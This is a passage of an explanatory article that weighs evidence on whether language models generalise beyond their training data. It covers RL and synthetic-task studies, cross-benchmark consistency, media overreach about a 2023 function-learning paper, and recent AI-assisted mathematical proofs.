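| 2 to 10 | nearly always succeeds within 128 attempts | higher pass@1, no change in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 | sometimes succeeds | higher pass@128 after practice on 11 to 14 |
| 15 to 20 | almost never succeeds | higher pass@128 after practice on 11 to 14 |

The bottom row is the most informative because the models were never trained on problems that long. Pass@128 rose by as much as 42% when reinforcement learning used problems just beyond what the base model could reliably do. Training on familiar problems, or on ones with 17 to 20 operations, helped much less.

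Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides had studied problems of different difficulty. That is plausible, but the top row is weak evidence that reinforcement learning "only sharpens" existing abilities on familiar problems. The base model's pass@128 was already close to its maximum there, so training could not have raised it enough to reveal a new ability.

A second experiment varied how much the models had seen of a particular setting, such as the school. The first stage included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but in the other it included only two-operation problems. When these made up 0.1% of the training data or less, reinforcement learning failed in the second setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

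If the one percent refers to tokens, it still amounts to about 100 million. Half of the problems in the reinforcement learning stage also came from the second setting, at every length up to 20. The experiment therefore shows how much prior exposure to a setting a model needs before it can learn from practice there, but not that skills carry over to a setting it never practised.

Supervised training on well-chosen problems before reinforcement learning also helped. With total computation fixed, Zhang and colleagues used part of it for supervised training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then applied reinforcement learning. This beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, which fits the result in *Select and Improve*.

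### ReSyn and its 418 generated tasks

These studies mostly test transfer within one family of tasks. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, tried to teach reasoning more broadly by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the tasks. Starting from about 100 topics, the model wrote programs that generate problems and check answers. Automatic filtering left 418 programs, many more than the hundred or so hand-written generators in Reasoning Gym. He and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these programs.

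| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (harder versions) | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

He and colleagues emphasise the 27% relative gain on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but the score rose only about 3 points, from 11.2% to 14.29%. A program that always gave the most common correct answer for each task would score 13.1%, about 1 point below the trained model. The gain was also concentrated in a few of the 23 tasks, with the trained model significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. The improvement on those six is probably real, but the model still failed at most of the benchmark.

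The larger gain on BIG-Bench Hard was 9.3 points when the prompt had no worked examples, but only 2.8 points when it had three. Adding the examples raised the untrained model's score by 4.5 points, about half as much as training did without them. The trained model still scored higher without examples than the untrained model did with them.

Neither benchmark was entirely separate from the training. To choose topics for the training tasks, He and colleagues showed a language model one problem from each task in BIG-Bench Hard and asked it for keywords of one or two words. Keywords that short can't have leaked any answers, but they steered the training tasks towards the benchmark's subjects. BIG-Bench Extra Hard tests the same skills with harder problems, so the same concern applies.

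The 9-point gain on GSM8K is the strongest evidence of transfer in the table, because the topics were chosen without using the mathematics benchmarks. On AIME, correct answers rose from about 3 to about 4 out of 30.

He and colleagues also varied the number of tasks while keeping the number of problems at about 16,000. Training on 400 tasks gave 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 tasks and 71.2% for 25. Variety seems to help, as it did for small models trained from scratch. But 25 tasks did better than 100, so the choice of tasks, or chance, must also change the score by a point or more.

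### Logic exercises and realistic problems

A further study asks whether exercises without any real-world content help with problems that have it. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained models to imitate solutions by larger models to three kinds of exercise:

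- **Deduction:** find truth values that satisfy a logical formula.
- **Induction:** continue a number sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30.
- **Abduction:** work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true.

The tests were five sets of realistic problems, including detective stories and the checking of claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. With two student models, two teachers, four training methods and four sets of exercises (one for each kind and a mixture), they trained 64 models. These are the average scores on the realistic problems:

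| Student | Untrained | Best trained | Worst trained | Better than untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4% | 59.2% | 48.9% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4% | 71.0% | 55.3% | 9 of 32 |

Cao and colleagues report substantial gains of up to 14.60 points. That is the largest gain in 320 comparisons, and it comes from WinoWhy, which tests whether a model can tell good explanations from bad ones. Across all five tests, only 30 of the 64 trained models beat the untrained version. The exercises can help, but a recipe picked at random is slightly more likely to make the model worse.

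They also conclude that deduction transfers best. This holds for the Llama student when it learned from a Llama teacher. With a Qwen teacher, all four versions of the student trained on deduction did worse than the untrained model, and the student's best average came from abduction. The choice of teacher seems to matter as much as the kind of reasoning.

### Answer format, length and earlier exposure

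Some of the low scores in this study are probably due to models no longer giving usable answers, rather than to a loss of reasoning ability. Three Llama models trained on all three kinds of exercise scored exactly 0% on number sequences, while a fourth, trained on the same data by another method, scored 56%. On WinoWhy, one Qwen model fell from 71% to 20%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

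Failures to extract the model's answer can also inflate a gain. He et al. noticed that an earlier study had scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, at 62.7% on BIG-Bench Hard because its software often failed to find the answer in the model's output. After they changed the prompt and accepted more ways of stating the answer, the same model scored 70.4%. Any training that taught the model to state its answers in the expected form could have produced much of that difference. Their own training also rewards correct formatting, although they started from an instruction-following model to limit this effect. A useful control would be to train a second model with a reward for format alone and compare the gains.

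Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write more before it answers. If the extra text contains steps that the model used to skip, the improvement is real, but it may come from thoroughness rather than a new way of reasoning. An experimenter could test this by giving the model from before reinforcement learning the same number of tokens, either for one long answer or for several attempts from which the most common answer is chosen.

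Earlier exposure is the hardest of these problems to rule out. He and colleagues compared their training problems with GSM8K and found little similarity, but the comparison did not cover what Qwen had seen before they began. If its original training included similar school problems, practice on puzzles may have made it use that knowledge more consistently. Yuan and colleagues chose Llama partly because other researchers had found it a cleaner model for such experiments, and they invented functions it could not have seen. The same precaution would work for the task used to test transfer. After training a model on one set of puzzles, an experimenter could teach it the basic operations of a newly invented task and then test whether it can combine them.

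## From a narrow result to a broad claim

Suppose a small transformer trained on letter strings gets none of 200 new "rotate, then rotate" problems right. People might use this result to support any of four claims, from narrow to very broad:

| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| This model fails at this task | The problems are solvable, the checker is correct, and neither the prompt nor an output limit caused the failure |
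| This way of training fails at this task | Further runs with other random starting weights fail too |
| Transformers can't do this task | No other training data, size, position scheme or use of written steps would help |
| Language models don't reason | The task requires reasoning, anything that reasons would succeed at it, and the result carries over to other tasks and models |

Even the narrowest claim can be wrong. The largest river-crossing puzzles in Apple's study had no solution, so a score of zero on them was not evidence about any model's ability. The claim about training needs evidence from more than one training run, because the ten models that Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained on the same addition data differed widely in their accuracy on long sums.

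Experiments alone can hardly establish the claim about transformers, since nobody can try every way of training them. The Allen Institute for AI went from a narrow result to this broad claim in a summary of its own research. Its researchers trained models extensively on tasks such as multiplication and logic puzzles. The models did well on problems like those in training but "utterly failed" on others. The summary concludes that transformers face an inherent challenge because they write one token after another, and that asking them to write out their steps can't resolve it. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, was more careful in a January 2025 Quanta Magazine article, saying that models "might not be able to reason beyond what they have seen".

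Transformers repeatedly failed on longer sums until Zhou, Bradley and colleagues changed the number format, and the models that then succeeded still generated one token at a time. Multiplication may be harder to fix, but the failure of one method doesn't show that every method will fail. A mathematical proof could show that, but only for the kind of network it covers.

The claim about reasoning also depends on how reasoning is defined. If it means applying a known rule without ever making a mistake, one failure is enough to show that a model doesn't reason, but then people don't reason either. Under a less demanding definition, such as sometimes reaching an answer by working through steps, one failure is almost irrelevant.

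### What one success or failure can settle

One valid failure refutes the claim that a model always succeeds at a task, and one success refutes the claim that it never can, provided the model didn't recall the answer or guess it by luck. A correct 1,000-digit sum is therefore much stronger evidence than a correct answer to a yes-or-no question, which is easy to guess.

Few people defend either of these extreme claims. People usually want to know how often a model succeeds, which can't be determined from one case. Synthetic tasks are good for measuring this because a generator can supply as many random problems as the experimenter wants. If a model solves all 300 problems from a generator, its failure rate on that generator's problems is very probably below 1%.

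This calculation works because the 300 problems are a random sample of what the generator produces, but they aren't a random sample of reasoning problems in general, and nobody knows how to draw one. Testing the model on 3,000 more problems from the same generator would make the estimate more precise, but we wouldn't learn anything more about how well the model reasons about tax law or chess. To generalize from one task to another, we need evidence that models that succeed on one tend to succeed on the other.

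### Whether one test predicts another

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, looked for such evidence using natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "A woman is playing the violin" implies "Someone is making music" but not "The concert is sold out". The examples are ordinary sentences rather than generated puzzles, but the task has unusually many test sets that differ in known ways.

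The researchers fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, two of the study's eight datasets, and tested each model on the seven datasets it had not been trained on. The models came from two open families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). These are the largest models' average scores over three runs, after training on 128 SNLI examples. Guessing would score 50%.

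| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Someone who tested OPT only on MNLI would conclude that it had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. If they had used only PAWS, whose sentence pairs use nearly the same words, they would conclude that it had learned nothing that carries over. Which model looks better also depends on the test. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, and OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS.

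Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether the scores on different test sets rise and fall together during training. They usually will to some extent, simply because a model that is getting better at the original task tends to get better at related ones. To remove this effect, the researchers saved each model at several points in training and fitted a curve that predicts its score on a test set from its in-distribution score at the same point. The residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

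residual = actual score − score predicted from the in-distribution score

Suppose a model scores 90% on SNLI at one saved point, and the curves predict 80% on MNLI and 60% on HANS. If it scores 84% and 57%, its residuals are +4 and −3. The partial correlation between MNLI and HANS is the correlation between their residuals over all the saved points. It is positive if the model tends to score above the prediction on both at the same points.

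The partial correlations followed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations weren't stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made no substantial difference.

Some of this may be noise. Scores from neighbouring points in one training run are not independent, and two unrelated scores that drift during a run can easily appear strongly correlated in either direction. With three runs per model, that noise could hide a modest general ability. The correction also removes information a user would want. Among the OPT models trained on SNLI, the largest did best on five of the seven other test sets, and all sizes were close to guessing on the remaining two. Model size was therefore some guide to performance on other test sets, even if a surprisingly good score on one of them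 wasn't.

The study covers only one type of task, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters. It didn't test reasoning models, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the test sets were in the models' training data. Results might be more consistent for newer models or for tasks that are more alike. But Boglioni and colleagues looked for consistent results across tests and didn't find them. People who treat success or failure on one unfamiliar test as a measure of how well a model generalises are assuming that consistency.

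### The 2023 function-learning paper

In November 2023, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni of Google DeepMind published *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, a paper about small transformers trained from scratch on mathematical functions. Many readers took it as a verdict on large language models. The training data were lists of inputs and outputs. A list might pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 5, then give 4 and leave the output blank. A model that works out the function 2x + 1 will answer 9. Its weights don't change while it does this, so it has to learn the function from the examples in the list, which is called in-context learning.

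The main model had 9.5 million parameters and trained on about a billion lists. Some models trained on only one family of functions, and others on a mixture of two, such as straight lines and waves. The models trained on a mixture did almost as well on each family as models trained on that family alone, so they could evidently identify the family from a few examples.

The models did worse on two other tests. When the researchers added a line and a wave together, the models predicted the result reasonably well if one of the two dominated, but erratically if both contributed a lot. In the other test, the models predicted waves well at somewhat rare frequencies but failed at extremely rare ones. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion lists would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

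Yadlowsky and colleagues reported strong evidence that transformers can choose between families they were trained on, but only "limited evidence" that transformers can go beyond those families. They suggested that in-context learning "may be more closely tied" to what the training data cover than to any general ability built into the network. They stated that they had not trained on text, and left open whether the results carry over to language. They also tried to train a version that takes numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but its loss barely fell.

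The news coverage dropped most of these limits. Business Insider wrote that the race to build human-level AI seemed to have "suffered a major blow", and that transformers do badly on tasks that go "even remotely" beyond their training data. The results on somewhat rare frequencies contradict the second claim. Another Business Insider headline, listed in This Week Health's *Google researchers may have just turned the race to AGI upside down* (2023), credited the upheaval to "a single paper". The website Basic Thinking reported that AI models are in principle "not intelligent at all". These claims about tasks and intelligence were based on a result about sums of lines and waves.

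The researchers' wording made it needlessly easy to read the result broadly. Their abstract opens with large language models and ends with the abilities of "high-capacity sequence models". A shorter workshop version, *Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* (Yadlowsky et al., 2023), ends very similarly. A network with 9.5 million parameters doesn't have high capacity, since even the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019 had more than ten times as many. Business Insider did mention near the end of its article that the researchers had used a "GPT-2 scale" model.

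Some experts noticed the gap at the time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that the paper "isn't even about LLMs", but he welcomed its effect because he thought people were finally accepting the models' limits. Jim Fan of Nvidia didn't find the result surprising. He thought language models work so well because their training text covers almost every kind of task people care about. If he is right, the 2023 result could be correct and still have few practical consequences.

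Reports on DataAlchemy also jumped from results on a network trained on letter strings to claims about whether language models can truly reason. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* was one of them, but it also tried the leap-year question on which a Gemini model had contradicted itself in the study, and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly.

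### Training functions that span the test

A later study found that transformers can generalize beyond the functions in their training data under some conditions. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2026, first released in May 2025), Kwon, Xu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style network on three waves, cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). Each training list used one wave, scaled up or down, and never a combination. The network still predicted combinations of all three with negligible error. A network trained on only one of the waves became less accurate as the test functions differed more from that wave.

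They also proved a version of this result for a simplified one-layer transformer. It has to learn functions of the form y = w · x, where w is a list of weights. In training, the weights come from one of two sets of directions at right angles to each other, and each set has r directions. In the test, the weights point somewhere in between, at an angle θ from the first set. If training covered both sets, the error can get as close as one likes to the unavoidable noise at every angle, given enough examples. If training covered only the first set, the extra error with unlimited examples is

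r · sin²θ

With r = 5, the extra error is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, where the model's predictions capture nothing of the function. With both sets and no noise, 540 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 0.1.

A map gives a rough idea of why this works. A model trained on movements due north and movements due east has learned to measure along both axes, so it can also measure a movement to the north-east. No such movement appeared in training, so the total variation distance between the training and test data is as large as it can be, but the method the model learned still applies. A model trained only on movements to the north ignores the eastward part.

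Kwon and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as closely related work, and the two results don't contradict each other. Kwon's training functions all belong to one fixed space, while the 2023 mixtures combined different kinds of function. With three fixed waves, the same calculation of three weights fits both the pure waves and their combinations. Separating a line from a wave of unknown frequency takes a different calculation from fitting either one alone, and the 2023 training data never required it.

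So the claim that "transformers can't generalise beyond their training data" is false if it means they never can, since one of them did. Their ability to generalise depends on which procedure they learn from the training data. With letter strings, for example, training on many varied instructions produced models that could follow new ones. Neither study tested language, so neither shows which procedures a language model has learned.

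### Retrieval, algorithms and results

The best-known critics and defenders of language models often answer different questions. Subbarao Kambhampati wants to know how the models work. In Quanta Magazine, he described his working hypothesis that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought fills the context with text that makes a useful continuation more likely, and the words needn't describe any reasoning. Kambhampati doesn't deny that the results are good. When asked about a recent mathematical proof by an OpenAI model, he said "we are in wondrous times."

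His hypothesis fits the maze experiments, in which models learned from search records that belonged to other mazes. It is hard to test in general because almost any problem a model solves resembles something in a very large body of text. To get a prediction from it, he would have to specify beforehand which similarities matter. If familiar wording mattered most, random names in the planning tasks should have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance far more than they did. If models can also retrieve a problem's structure, retrieval looks a lot like applying a method.

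Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a similar middle position in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that language models extrapolate from what they learned in training, which is more than repeating it but less than advanced reasoning.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a stronger claim. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he welcomes Apple's puzzle results as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it.

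Marcus concludes that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms and that the chance of models like Claude or o3 reaching human-level general intelligence is "truly remote".

A counterexample like the combined waves doesn't refute the claim that networks *tend* to break down. But the claim has the same weakness as the retrieval hypothesis, because nobody can say exactly where a deployed model's training distribution ends. Critics who draw that boundary only after seeing the score can call every failure out of distribution and every success in distribution. The forecast also depends on later models of the same kind keeping this tendency, which the puzzles can't establish.

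Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that written reasoning improves models' results, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed. A study from Northeastern University and Berkeley supports her last point, finding that 30 to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it may seem, because double-checking a correct result also has no effect on the answer. Mitchell's main concern is trust. She wants models to be right for the right reasons, since people will also use them where nobody can easily check the answer.

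Tal Linzen's standard, the reliable application of an algorithm, is the easiest of these standards to test, and synthetic tasks test it well. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can't do more. He also told Quanta that OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would". Good results alone can't establish that, because it is a claim about how the model works.

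These positions can be compatible, since a model could work by approximate retrieval and fail to apply algorithms reliably but still solve problems that matter to scientists.

### Comparing models with people

Goedecke's broadest objection to the DataAlchemy study is that people fail in the same ways. They rely on templates, include irrelevant details, overthink easy problems and give up on hard ones, and experts often reason badly outside their own field. He argues that the "principled reasoner" the study compares language models to doesn't exist. He suggests that anyone who calls AI reasoning fake should either assess how well people reason or define real reasoning precisely.

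This is a good objection because if people reason and still fail a test, failing it can't show that a model doesn't reason. But the failure can still matter. Marcus concedes that many people would make mistakes on an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, but replies that this is why we invented computers, and he wants an AI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. That is reasonable to want from a product, but it doesn't answer whether the model reasons. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, told Marcus that they weren't claiming that people have no limits. He said they had looked at the models' written steps and found the process illogical. This argument depends on those steps showing how the model reached its answer, which they may not.

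Goedecke's comparison with experts also mixes two kinds of failure. A cardiologist who gets a question about tax law wrong usually lacks the facts. DataAlchemy's models had practised both operations but failed to combine them in a new order. The human equivalent would be someone who can reverse a word and can capitalise it, but can't do one after the other.

A fair comparison would start by giving people and models the same problems and scoring them in the same way. The rest is harder to get right:

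- **Presentation.** People in the ConceptARC study saw coloured pictures, while the models in the main comparison received rows of digits, which suggest different rules.
- **Memory and tools.** A person with pencil and paper should be compared with a model that can keep notes, and a model that runs code with a person who has a computer.
- **Practice.** A model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles, while most volunteers are seeing their first.
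- **Choice of people.** The claim that humans can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game depends on the best testers, and by OpenAI's estimate the average tester did far worse.
- **Effort.** Volunteers who have to write out 1,023 moves may fail because they are bored, and a model may stop early because its training favours short answers.

Even then, the overall scores may be less informative than how they change when the task is altered. People and models might both score 80% on a familiar version, but only one group might drop to 40% on an altered version, much as the models did with the shuffled alphabets. Marcus describes a similar experiment from 1999, in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated a pattern in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. Both comparisons are evidence about the models tested, which are now old.

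### Mathematics at the frontier

The strongest evidence against sweeping negative claims comes from research mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better:

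n^(1 + C / log log n)

The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. The model found arrangements for infinitely many n with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, which means that doubling the number of points gives about 1% more than double the pairs. The best proven upper limit is still much higher, at about n^(4/3), so the model disproved the conjecture but did not fully solve the problem.

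Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, called the model's original proof completely valid. Hulick's (2026) *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* also calls the result correct, though it raises questions about how mathematicians check proofs and credit ideas.

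Outsiders have not verified how the model found it. OpenAI says that the model was general-purpose, that nobody had aimed it at this problem, and that it worked autonomously. The company published the prompt and what Bubeck calls the chain of thought, but Quanta points out that the latter is a rewritten summary that two people produced with help from another OpenAI model. OpenAI also says it tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but does not say how many the model failed to solve.

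The proof can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found it, but its ingredients could have been. The model took tools that number theorists have used for decades and applied them to plane geometry. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) argues that the model cleverly combined existing ideas without pioneering new techniques. That makes the proof less revolutionary as mathematics, but DataAlchemy's models could not produce new combinations of familiar parts. Sawin writes that it wasn't obvious to any human why the key step works. The obvious approach was to take ever larger pieces of one number system, which leads back to Erdős's old result. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to ever richer number systems.

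Scores on difficult problem sets have also risen quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. A benchmark score also can't show how much the model had trained on similar problems. Still, Astra's score and its 62.7% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games make it very hard to maintain that these models succeed only on problems they have memorised.

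In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to develop a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Before anyone had verified it, James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that it was correct at 98 to 99%, according to bdnews24's *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He cautioned that the checkers also had to confirm that the proof established the intended statement.

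International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof a day after the proof was released. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. The formal proof has about 17 million lines, and Maynard noted that no human fully understands it yet. Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach, so the result is stronger evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone.

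### Rare successes and unreliable execution

A model can prove a famous theorem and still make mistakes in a long routine task, because one correct proof is enough in mathematics, however many attempts fail. Suppose a model can prove 1 in 100 open problems, and a reliable checker rejects every wrong proof. If the model tries 500 problems, it will probably prove about five, and the chance that it proves at least one is over 99%. All five proofs might make the news, even though the model failed on 99% of the problems.

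Suppose a model processes invoices correctly 99.9% of the time. It is far more reliable than the mathematician in the last example, but it will make about ten mistakes in 10,000 invoices, and without a checker nobody will know which invoices are wrong. A user who needs every invoice to be right may find it less useful than a simple conventional program.

Both cases rely on checking the model's steps. Lean rejects any invalid step, however convincing it looks, and the voting procedure removed wrong moves from the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Kambhampati and Mitchell both point out that ordinary software often guides and verifies the best AI systems. Such checks can make a system reliable even when its model isn't, but they are much harder to build for legal advice or medical diagnosis.

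This doesn't fully explain the unit distance proof, because OpenAI says the model produced it without such software. A long proof fails if any essential step is wrong, so the model must have either made few mistakes or found and corrected its own. That is evidence that it can sustain a long argument. But a mistake is easier to notice in a proof, where a wrong step may make no sense, than in a list of 1,023 similar moves, so we can't infer from the proof how the same model would do on the list.

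Measuring how often a model succeeds requires choosing the problems before the model sees them, fixing the number of attempts and reporting every failure. OpenAI did part of this for the unit distance problem when, after the proof had been verified, it measured how often its models solved the problem again with different amounts of computing. That shows how repeatable this success is, but OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it.
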